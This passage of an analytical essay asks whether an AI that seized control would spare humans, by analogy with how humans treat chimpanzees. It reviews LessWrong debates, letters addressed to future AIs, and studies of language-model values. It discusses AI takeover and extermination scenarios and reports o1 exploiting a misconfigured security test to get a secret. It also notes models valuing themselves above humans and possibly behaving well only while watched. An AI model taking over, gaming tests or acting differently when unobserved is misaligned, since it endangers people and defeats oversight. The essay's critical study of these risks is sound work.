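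| Hidden code may punish it, or it may be in a simulated test | Its survival or its goals | Someone may already have power over it |
| Aliens may judge it | The same | It may meet aliens who are strong and value biological life |
| Its own creations may follow its example | Safety from its distant agents | It won't fully control them |
| There may be a universal morality | Doing right once it knows what is right | It hasn't yet discovered all of morality |
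| Humans are cheap to keep | Humans, at least a little, or one of the reasons above | It will be extremely rich |

Only the appeal to universal morality concerns what the AI ought to do. The other arguments would apply equally to any species that was useful or had powerful friends. Nor is it a sufficient reason to spare humans that the AI would give up little by doing so. People mowing a lawn would lose almost nothing by leaving one blade of grass standing, but they don't do it. *Dear Paperclip Maximizer, Please Don’t Turn Off the Simulation* openly sets aside morality and argues that humans might notice the AI's blind spots.

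One commenter replied to Miller and colleagues' letter in the role of an AI that wants only to produce squiggles. It would keep humans around only while it was unsure whether they were useful. This is a good point, because the faster a mind learns, the less its uncertainty about our value protects us. Another commenter objected that none of the arguments clearly gives an AI a reason to keep human lives worth living, so if they succeeded, humans might suffer instead of going extinct. Others noted that parts of the letter read like threats.

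The letter could also work without persuading anyone. Miller and colleagues invite people to share copies so that the text enters the training data of future AIs, where it might affect their values. The attitudes the text conveys would then matter more than the quality of its arguments. That makes a letter full of traps and hidden punishments a strange choice, because telling an AI to behave well because someone may be watching gives it no reason to behave well when unobserved.

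Chakrabarti (2025) rewrote the letter for a more reflective reader. He keeps most of the prudential arguments but treats the AI as a possible successor that can weigh reasons, including reasons that favour no species. Miller and colleagues hoped that created agents would not eliminate their creators, while Chakrabarti writes of a norm against doing so "absent overridingly strong reasons". In a note he warns that human intuitions about norms probably won't carry over to the AI without large changes, because they come from creatures with short lives and similar minds who live close together. This caveat considerably weakens his argument.

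Chakrabarti also admits that humans haven't always treated weaker creatures well. His answer, which he calls inadequate, is that humanity is a work in progress and that many people have opposed slavery and factory farming. He asks for less than Miller and colleagues do. He wants the AI to wait, perhaps for hundreds of years, and consult a reasonably large number of thoughtful people before it replaces humans, but he doesn't expect humans to stay in charge for ever. He is asking for deference as well as mercy, and a reader would need to value human judgement to grant it. In *Epistle to the Successors*, which introduced the project, he accepts that the arguments are human guesses about what an AI would see as its own interests.

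A rebuttal to the 2023 letter, also posted on LessWrong, is written as advice to the AI. It assumes that the AI wants freedom and safety above all and expects humans never to accept second place. On that view, billions of humans are a constant danger because they could build rival AIs. The rebuttal dismisses talk of simulations as religion aimed at machines. It also reverses the argument about aliens by suggesting that any aliens we meet may be AIs themselves, who could think badly of humans for keeping AI in servitude. This raises the problem with q again, because the audience whose approval matters might side with the AI.

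The rebuttal's moral argument is that people who eat meat and sterilise their pets have no right to expect better from an AI. But hypocrisy doesn't remove anyone's moral status, just as being a thief doesn't make it acceptable for others to rob you. The argument also doesn't apply to infants or vegetarians, and it relies on the assumption that being cleverer and more creative entitles a species to use others, which is the point in dispute. It has more force against appeals to precedent, because those use how humans have behaved as evidence.

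The rebuttal's best point is that most of the letter's arguments would be satisfied if the AI kept a few thousand humans in a space habitat, where they could still prove useful or impress visiting aliens. That would be concern for the species, like the concern people show for the Tapanuli orangutan. Only an argument that each human matters for her own sake would give the AI a reason to spare the other eight billion.

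## Whether advanced AI would spare humans as humans spare apes

A superintelligence could owe humans a great deal and still give them nothing. Predicting its conduct takes a different argument, which usually starts from how humans treat weaker beings:

1. Humans spend a little of what they have on weaker beings who give them nothing in return, as the American government does on retired chimpanzees.
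2. An advanced AI may acquire similar values, because its developers train it on human writing and reward it for treating people well.
3. Once the AI is rich enough, sparing humanity would cost it only a tiny share of its resources.
4. So it may spare humanity, even if it mostly wants other things.

The argument is about an AI that has already taken control and doesn't share most human goals. The argument's defenders generally think such a takeover would be a disaster, but that humans might survive it.

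### What an indifferent AI would do

In *But why would the AI kill us?* (LessWrong, 2023), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that warns about advanced AI, considers an AI that doesn't care about humans at all. Whatever its goals, it could probably pursue them better with more energy. It could get some from living things and vastly more from the Sun. If it surrounded the Sun with collectors (a Dyson sphere), Earth would freeze, so the AI could kill everyone without wanting anything from their bodies. Soares adds that people who had built one superintelligence might build a rival, and that killing them looks easier than guarding against this for ever.

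Soares expects readers to object that humans haven't killed all the cows. He answers that humans can't yet turn a cow's matter into anything more useful than a cow, and that the number of horses fell sharply once people had cars. The remaining horses survive largely because some people like them. An AI that liked having humans around would keep them too. But Soares thinks that giving an AI even a slight concern for humans that lasts as the AI becomes more capable is almost as hard as giving it human values in full.

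Paul Christiano, another American AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that Soares had left out the quantities. He guessed that killing humans would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. He thought the main drawback of sparing them was delay, because industry growing at full speed would wreck the climate, and keeping Earth habitable might slow the AI down by about a month. Even a faint preference about humans, for or against, would outweigh a gain that small. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting the environment or on honouring gods they don't believe in. Christiano doubted that anyone could be confident that a mind with complicated preferences would have none about the civilisation that made it.

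He still put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%. He thought the most likely cause was conflict between AIs. AIs as a group would gain very little by expanding a few days sooner, but one of them could gain a much larger share at the others' expense, and that AI might not stop to protect humans. A fairly weak AI might also kill many people to take control, or an AI might have a specific goal that humans obstruct, such as turning Earth into a data centre.

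Soares replied that he expects a single AI to win too quickly for long wars over resources. He also stressed that his post was only about a completely indifferent AI, and that whether a real one would care slightly was a separate question. Another commenter gave a 50% chance that an AI that had taken over would kill more than 99% of people, and later lowered this to about 20%. All these figures are personal judgements, useful mainly as evidence that people who largely agree about the danger of a takeover can disagree widely about whether anyone would survive it.

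### Christiano's idea of kindness

In a comment on another of Soares's posts that year, Christiano defined kindness as the share of its resources that an agent would spend on giving existing weaker agents what they want. A farmer who keeps cows because they look good in a field isn't kind in this sense, because he might replace them with prettier ones. Nor is an AI that would replace humans with some better creature. Christiano thinks humans would collectively spend well over a millionth of their resources on whatever weak agents exist, and that an AI that spent a far smaller share might still let humanity live.

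His case begins with humans, the only highly intelligent species anyone has observed, who have some kindness. A sample of one is weak evidence. But any species about to build a superintelligence would ask whether it was going to be kind, so humans aren't singling out kindness just because they happen to have it, as they might be if they predicted that an AI would love music. Humans developed some kindness towards powerless strangers even though evolution didn't select for it, and AI developers at least reward their systems for behaving well towards people. If an AI's preferences are a jumble of many parts, there are many chances for a trillionth of them to be kind.

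Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded Soares's institute, attributes human kindness to a series of accidents. Early humans lived among relatives and allies, had to exchange favours, and predicted each other's behaviour through empathy. An AI would have a different history, so he expects it to have almost no kindness. Christiano replied that a longer list of causes makes the human level of kindness look more ordinary. If kindness is the sum of ten independent factors of similar size, it varies across species, relative to its average, only about a third as much as it would with one factor, because the highs and lows partly cancel out. This reasoning is good for aliens who also evolved in groups, but much less persuasive for AI. It requires the factors to contribute something on average, and the two men disagree about whether they would in a trained machine.

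Soares instead objected that an agent could satisfy weaker agents' preferences in many ways, most of them bad. For example, an AI might grant humans any wish, and only the most careful people would survive what they asked for. It isn't even clear what it would mean to give a baby what it wants. Soares also doubted that humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He thought that if humans met a young alien civilisation, they would rather teach it the meaning of friendship than give it what it asked for.

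Christiano answered that ordinary people change their approach when they learn that someone hates their help, and that noticing people don't want to die doesn't require deep philosophy. He seems right about killing. Soares has the stronger argument about slower changes, because people might welcome each step and still end up in a state they would once have found horrible. During the exchange, Soares moved slightly towards thinking that an AI might warp existing humans instead of killing them.

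Everyone in the dispute over the Alamogordo chimpanzees claimed to want what was best for the animals, but they disagreed for years about whether that meant moving them, and nobody could ask the chimpanzees. Humans could at least tell an AI which kinds of help they would hate. That would remove one source of error, but the AI might still be tempted to overrule them.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, doubted that concern for existing beings would survive long reflection. He thought he might come to care about the best possible minds, with no special regard for those alive in 2022, and that an AI could do the same. Christiano thought utilitarians might reach this conclusion but most people would not. Some thoughtful people come close to it. Singer, for example, said he would accept the removal of humanity if nothing else could prevent much greater misery. So reflection could weaken an AI's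 kindness without making the AI selfish.

The computer scientist Wei Dai suggested that if an AI's values are so varied that a trillionth of them are kind, another trillionth might consist of enjoying power over others or watching enemies suffer. Christiano had set spite aside because he was arguing only against the claim that an AI would care too little either way. But such an AI could be cruel with as few resources as it would need to be kind, so it is not purely good news for humans that keeping them alive would take few resources.

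### Yudkowsky on tiny costs

In a 2024 essay, Yudkowsky answered people who say that superintelligences will leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. He calculated that an AI would give up about 4.5 ten-billionths of its energy by leaving a gap in a Dyson sphere big enough to let sunlight through to Earth. The same share of the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, is $77. Arnault can spare that much, but this is no reason to expect him to send it to you, and Yudkowsky argued that the same is true of an AI and Earth's sunlight.

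Yudkowsky also doesn't think humans could buy their sunlight by trading with an AI. The economic result that two countries can both gain from trade, even if one is better at producing everything, assumes that the weaker country goes on existing. It doesn't show that the stronger country gains more from trading than from taking the other's land. Horses could still work after cars arrived, but their work was often worth less than the hay they ate.

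Yudkowsky also argues that an AI would want all the sunlight, because developers make money from systems that solve hard problems, and such systems have to be persistent. His example is o1, a model that OpenAI was testing in 2024 on computer-security puzzles. In one puzzle, the target program had failed to start. The model found a mistake in the test's set-up, used it to launch a new copy of the target, and had that copy print the secret o1 was supposed to steal. Yudkowsky says that if a company built an AI that was content with one solar panel in the woods, it would count that AI as a failure and build another. He adds that a lazy AI might create a hard-working one to save itself effort.

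Several readers found the comparison with Arnault unfair. Arnault has given something like $100 million to charity, so someone who predicted that he would spare a little for the less fortunate would have been right. More importantly, humans already have the sunlight, so they wouldn't be asking for a gift. One reader suggested imagining that Arnault had seized your small company, which used to earn you $77 a year, and built it into his fortune. Many people in his position would agree to keep paying you the $77 so that you didn't starve.

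That is a better picture of the moral situation, and it shows that the prediction depends on motive, since Arnault would pay because he has ordinary human feelings about ruining someone for $77. Another reader pointed out that humans would be one claimant among many. If the AI owed an Earth to the species that started its line, every earlier AI that contributed to it might want one too. Yudkowsky said he was refuting only the inference from a large solar system to a safe Earth, and that Arnault could easily spend $77 on anything he actually wanted. He and Christiano agree that an AI would need some motive to spare humans, even if doing so took few of its resources, but they disagree about how likely that motive is.

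On the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares answer people who think it would be fine for better minds to replace humans. One is Google's co-founder Larry Page, who, according to the New York Times, called Elon Musk a "specieist" for siding with humans against digital life. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that they care about minds of every kind, including artificial ones, and hope that humanity will build superintelligence one day. But they argue that most possible minds don't value other minds, so letting such a mind take over the universe would destroy the variety that Page's side hopes for. Soares illustrates this with a story about an AI that kills everyone, including the children of distant aliens, and fills the galaxies with elaborate puppet shows that nobody watches.

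The claim about most possible minds is plausible, but the minds companies are likely to build are not a random sample of them, because they learn from an enormous amount of human writing and people then train them to be helpful. This is the best reply for Christiano's side. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that training on human text teaches a system what kindness is, because it needs to know this to predict people, but doesn't make the system kind.

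### Chimpanzee budgets and sunlight

The shares in this argument are easier to compare in a common unit. Earth's share of the Sun's light is the area of its disc divided by the area of a sphere around the Sun at Earth's distance:

πR² / 4πd² = R² / 4d²

With a radius R of 6,400 km and a distance d of 150 million km, this comes to about 0.45 parts per billion. The table's figure for the loss from delay is based on a rough cosmological estimate that the expansion of space makes one five-billionth of the still-reachable galaxies unreachable each year.

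| Share | Parts per billion |
|---|---|
| NIH's chimpanzee spending ($8 million) in US federal spending (about $7 trillion) | 1,100 |
| Human kindness, on Christiano's estimate | more than 1,000 |
| An AI's gain from killing humans, on Christiano's estimate | 0.001 to 1 |
| Earth's share of sunlight | 0.45 |
| Reachable galaxies lost through a month's delay | 0.02 |
| Energy used by eight billion human bodies (100 watts each) in the Sun's output | 0.000002 |

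The rough figures for sunlight and delay both fall within Christiano's range, so his estimate of what an AI would give up by sparing humans holds up fairly well. The share of its budget that the federal government spends on 343 chimpanzees is about 2,500 times as large as the share of the Sun's light that reaches Earth. An AI that set aside the same share of its resources for humans could provide Earth's sunlight about 2,500 times over.

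The share of NIH's budget spent on its chimpanzees doesn't predict that advanced AI would spare humans, because a group's share of a budget depends on its size as well as on concern for it. The chimpanzees' share would probably be larger if NIH had bred ten times as many, and it will be zero when the last of them dies, perhaps around 2062, even if people's concern for them stays the same.

People also chose this example because the money exists. Earth receives 0.45 parts per billion of the Sun's light, and the same share of the federal budget is about $3,200 a year, which would pay for seven weeks of one chimpanzee's care. The government could help many other creatures for that amount but gives them nothing, because it has never had a reason to consider them, not because it weighed their interests and found $3,200 too much. Humans would need to be among the beings an AI considers. The government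 considers NIH's chimpanzees because Congress passed a law about animals that government scientists had used.

The amount an AI spends on caring for humans does not show how much it harms them. It could spend a millionth of its resources on a few humans while the rest of its activity made Earth uninhabitable.

Suppose that an AI would give up a share v of its resources to keep humans alive, and that doing so would take a share c. Unless the AI has another reason to spare humans, it does so only if v is greater than c. The physics and Christiano's guesses suggest that c is very small, and therefore that very little concern would be enough. NIH's budget is weak evidence about v for Americans and chimpanzees, but it isn't direct evidence about v for an AI and humans. For an AI and humans, v might be zero or, if Wei Dai's worry is right, accompanied by something worse.

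### Whether apes are a good model for humans

*Are We Their Chimps?*, a 2025 LessWrong post, argues for the analogy. Its author expects a capable AI with wide knowledge to see humans as its precursors and identify with them, as humans identify to some extent with chimpanzees. Shared memories would strengthen the bond. The author also expects the AI to want to preserve itself, and concludes that it would protect humans as part of what it identifies with. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, has made a related comparison with a mother and her child.

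The first commenter said that chimpanzees don't have many rights. The author replied that Jane Goodall spent her life speaking up for them. The commenter doubted that her concern came from intelligence, since leading mathematicians don't consistently become conservationists. The author then suggested that attention limits human concern, and that a superintelligence could care about many more things at once.

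Human spending on apes counts against this suggestion. Governments have known for decades that apes are declining. The whole world may spend roughly $200 million a year on wild apes, and the United States could add $400 million a year for less than 0.01% of its federal budget, but it chooses not to. As another commenter said, people care more about other things and knowingly sacrifice chimpanzees' welfare to get them. A mind with unlimited attention could do the same with humans.

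The same commenter objected that humans will build superintelligence but developed from chimpanzees. In fact, humans and chimpanzees both descend from an ape that lived some six or seven million years ago, so chimpanzees are neither humanity's makers nor its ancestors. Humans would be more closely connected to an AI than chimpanzees are to humans in one way, since humans would have designed it and written much of what it learned from. The connection would be weaker in another way, because humans and apes inherited similar faces, fears and attachments to their young from a common ancestor, while an AI would have learned about these things from text and images.

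It is uncertain whether having created the AI would help humans. One participant compared humans to the AI's gods and said that gods haven't been very successful at getting people to do what they want. Kinship with humans doesn't seem to protect apes much either, since people in the vaccine experiment described earlier were slightly more willing to sacrifice chimpanzees than squirrels.

Human sympathy for animals is probably an extension of feelings that evolved for children and companions. AI systems have no such evolutionary history, but their training does reward them for seeming to care about the people they serve. That might produce real concern or only skill at appearing concerned. Christiano found one argument against his own view compelling: evolution shaped human motives mostly before humans were clever enough to reason their way around them, whereas developers keep training AI systems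 as they become more capable. If kindness lowers a system's score, training could gradually remove it. He thinks this matters only where kindness is a disadvantage in training, and it often isn't when people are paying for a helpful system.

Some AIs might care about humans slightly more than others, and some might be slightly better at seizing resources. If AIs build further AIs and compete for space and energy, those that devote nothing to humans could come to outnumber the rest. Devoting a billionth of an AI's resources to humans would make little difference in one round of competition, but the disadvantage could add up over many rounds, and in a war, the advantage of speed could be far greater. A caring AI could avoid this disadvantage if it were patient enough to compete as hard as any other at first and act on its kindness only after it had won, though Earth might not last until then.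 AIs might also agree early on not to fight, which would let small preferences survive.

Most people do nothing for apes, but a minority pays for sanctuaries, and the law generally lets people spend their money as they please. A similar arrangement may not exist among AIs. A few kind AIs might be enough to support humanity if many AIs shared control and respected one another's property, but there would be no such minority if one AI controlled everything.

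People usually harm apes as a side effect of seeking timber, minerals, palm oil or meat, and rarely set out to exterminate them. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, another LessWrong essay from 2025, argues that this should make us more hopeful about AI. It points out that farm animals suffer because farming them is useful, while a mature superintelligence would have no use for humans and so no reason to put them through anything similar. It also suggests that species are now most at risk when saving them is expensive, or when people don't notice the damage or can't coordinate to stop it. A superintelligence would notice the damage and could coordinate to stop it, using only a small share of its resources.

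The point about farming is sound, but it doesn't cover apes. Orangutans on Borneo have no role in the palm oil business and are in danger because they live where people want to plant trees. Humans similarly live on a planet whose energy and minerals an AI might want. The point about coordination is more helpful. Some of the people who clear ape habitat are poor, and the governments concerned have many other demands on their money, so humans might protect apes far better if they were much richer. The present record would then be too pessimistic a guide to how a very rich mind would act. Such a mind would still have to want the apes, or the humans, to survive. The essay accepts this and expresses the hope that training on human data will give AI at least as much concern as people would have for a civilisation of intelligent octopuses that they could save safely and almost for free.

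A commenter on the essay replied that humanity's treatment of indigenous peoples and extinct species is a reason to distrust values learned from human data. Human writing both records and condemns those acts, so it is hard to say whether an AI would learn from the acts or from the condemnation.

### Survival without control

*Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* describes the usual analogy as a point about power. Humans are rather like chimpanzees but substantially cleverer, and they control the future of life on Earth, including the future of chimpanzees. The analogy is more convincing as an argument that humans would lose control to advanced AI than as an argument that they would go extinct, since all the great ape species still exist but depend on human decisions.

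*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* similarly predicts that slightly friendly AIs would probably let humans live, and live well, on a small allotment of matter and energy, but that humans would permanently lose almost everything else they might have had. According to the essay, a civilisation starting from Earth could reach about four billion galaxies, which nobody else is known to have claimed. With only a tiny share of these resources, people could be healthy and safe but never able to grow into anything like the AIs in charge. The essay therefore argues for waiting, perhaps for a thousand years, until humans know how to build superintelligence without giving up the rest.

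Whether this is a terrible loss depends on what someone values. Most people have never thought about distant galaxies, and many would be relieved to hear that their children would live. For this reason, one commenter on Soares's post objected to people predicting that everyone will die when they mainly regret the loss of the galaxies. Soares denied that his post was misleading. He cares most about making the universe's future wonderful, but said that if he expected humans to survive confined to the solar system, he would agree that he shouldn't call it death. Forecasts should separate loss of control from human death, since a person could be confident that humans would lose control but quite unsure whether they would live.

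An outcome in which humans survive but have no control may also be unstable. A commenter on the essay about disempowerment pointed out that only a narrow range of AI values would produce it. If AIs valued humans slightly less than other uses of the same resources, humans would die out. If AIs valued humans somewhat more, they would presumably give humans a real share of power. The essay's answer is that a competent AI would protect its own values from drifting, so a small concern for humans could last indefinitely. This would also make an unsatisfactory arrangement permanent, since nobody outside the AIs could change it.

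An AI could spare every living human and still end the human population. The retired chimpanzees at Chimp Haven have food, doctors, companions and keepers who care about them, but their managers prevent them from breeding. Soares thinks a slightly kind AI might at most offer humans a similar future, limited and eventually childless. A stingy AI might instead save the species but not the people now alive. In a comment on the disempowerment essay, its author imagines a superintelligence that lets everyone die and later restarts humanity from genetic records and the contents of the internet.

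Christiano's definition rules out the second outcome, because the people who died would be existing weak agents who wanted to live. It rules out the first only if the AI considers the wishes of the many people who want children. The definition requires the AI to give humans what they want, but not to let them decide how. People can want to run their own affairs, so a kind enough AI would have to give them some power. But an AI that spent only a trillionth of its resources on kindness could always decide that giving them a little more power wasn't worth the effort.

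### Species and capacity in language models

Nobody can test a superintelligence, but researchers have put some of the same dilemmas to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In *Speciesism in AI*, Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025) gave seven models three tests that psychologists had used on people. The models came from Anthropic, DeepSeek, OpenAI, Google, xAI, Meta and Alibaba. The researchers asked each question 50 times, using a setting that lets the answers vary.

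Americans average about 3.6 on the Speciesism Scale, where 7 is the most speciesist score, while the models scored between 1.8 and 3.3. In the sinking-boat dilemmas, however, the models looked more biased than people because they nearly always saved one human, even over 100 dogs or pigs. The third test used the scenario of dying humans and chimpanzees from *Humans first*.

| Who should get the medicine | People | Seven models |
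|---|---|---|
| Human or equally capable chimpanzee | The human | No preference in any model |
| Less capable human or more capable chimpanzee | The human | The chimpanzee in five, no preference in two |
| More capable human or less capable chimpanzee | The human | The human in six, no preference in one |
| More or less capable member of one species | Slight preference for the more capable | Strong preference for the more capable in nearly all |

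Jotautaitė and colleagues tentatively conclude that the models gave more weight to capacity than to species. This could also explain the boat results, because nothing in that test makes a dog as capable as a person. In the terms used at the start, the models had a larger T − D than people did and a D − A of about zero. The models may have learned this from their training text. *Speciesist bias in AI* (2022) found that text used to train language models reflects high regard for advanced mental abilities and tends to portray animals as lacking minds.

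The result is awkward for anyone hoping that AI will spare humans, though people who dislike speciesism might welcome it. If the choice were between a human and a superintelligence instead of a chimpanzee and a human, a rule that favours the more capable patient would save the superintelligence, while a human who favours humans would still save the human. So a model that has learned the human respect for intelligence without the human loyalty to humans has kept the part of human morality that is least useful to humans in that position.

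That is a long way to extrapolate from a choice about medicine. Preferring one patient in an emergency doesn't imply willingness to kill the other, as the experiments on people showed, and none of the seven models had to choose between a human and an AI. The patient descriptions also emphasized mental capacity and little else. Jotautaitė and colleagues say that a model might have weighed an irrelevant feature just as heavily if the question had stressed it. A test that varied cuteness or legal status as well as capacity could settle this.

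The study also has only seven subjects, because 50 answers from one model are more like 50 answers from one person than answers from 50 people. The researchers assume that the models' training text included these questionnaires, and warn that some models may detect a test and adjust their answers. All seven models have since been superseded, and nobody appears to have published the same comparison for the models of 2026.

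Other parts of the study suggest that the models mostly follow ordinary Western attitudes when a prompt doesn't specify capacities. The researchers had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet generate statements that treat animals as things to use, such as praise for a pigskin jacket. They checked the statements and gave 17 models the 1,003 they kept. On average, the models classed 86% of the statements as speciesist but only 34% as morally wrong. They condemned fur (49%) more often than meat (28%). When the researchers asked four models to continue sentences about killing or eating pigs, cows and chickens, the models went along with an average of 59% of them. They refused 95% of similar sentences about cats, dogs and dolphins. Newer and more capable models weren't consistently more critical of harm to animals, which is weak evidence against the hope that concern for weaker beings grows automatically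 with intelligence.

### Whether a model's choices fit together

A model's answers to a few dilemmas might not reflect consistent preferences. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested for such preferences more systematically. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as the model receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and asked 23 models to choose between pairs of them. They repeated each choice with the order reversed.

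From these choices they estimated how much each model valued each outcome. Their method treats the value of an outcome x as varying from one answer to the next around an average μ(x), with variance σ²(x). The probability that a model prefers x to y is then

P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. If one set of averages predicts choices well across thousands of pairs, the model's preferences are coherent in the sense that they fit a single ranking.

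Larger models fitted better and had more consistent preferences. For the largest, the chance of a circular preference among three outcomes (x over y, y over z and z over x) was below 1%. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models already have value systems of their own, and report cases in which models valued themselves above humans. If that held for powerful systems, it would be direct evidence against the second step of the argument that AI would spare humans.

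The coherence is a real finding, but it is less alarming than the word "values" suggests, because a person answering in the voice of a fictional king could also be perfectly consistent. The models also had to choose A or B and could not call two outcomes equally good. Jotautaitė and colleagues did offer a midpoint, and all seven models chose it when comparing an equally capable human and chimpanzee. A forced choice can turn a very slight leaning into a steady preference, and this might explain a preference for an AI over a human.

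Mazeika and colleagues also changed a model's preferences by training it to match the judgements of a simulated citizens' assembly. This reduced its political bias, including in situations not covered in training. So developers can alter these rankings, at least in models that can't resist. A future AI's concern for humans would then depend on what its developers chose to train and how well the training held up, and the rankings of a 2025 model are weak evidence about either.

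### From stated choices to conduct

Mazeika and colleagues describe their main method as one of stated preference, and most of the problems with human surveys are worse when the respondent is a model. A model that chooses to save a human gives up nothing. Companies train models by rewarding answers that people approve of, so a caring answer may reflect that training. A different instruction at the start of the conversation can produce a different character with different answers. A human respondent at least has one body and one life outside the survey, where researchers could check how she behaves.

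People don't reliably act on their stated values either. The caregivers Amelie Green described agreed, when someone reminded them, that the residents were people with rights. But their conduct changed with the setting, and there they had great power over people who couldn't complain. An AI in control of the world would have that kind of power over everyone, and no present model has been in that position.

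A more informative test would give a model a practical task in which protecting someone weaker slowed it down, without mentioning the conflict. Researchers could then vary the delay and see when the model stopped protecting the weaker party. That point would be a revealed preference and a rough measure of v. But people would still be able to watch, correct and switch off the model, and it might protect the weak only while that is true, for the same reason that it passes other tests.
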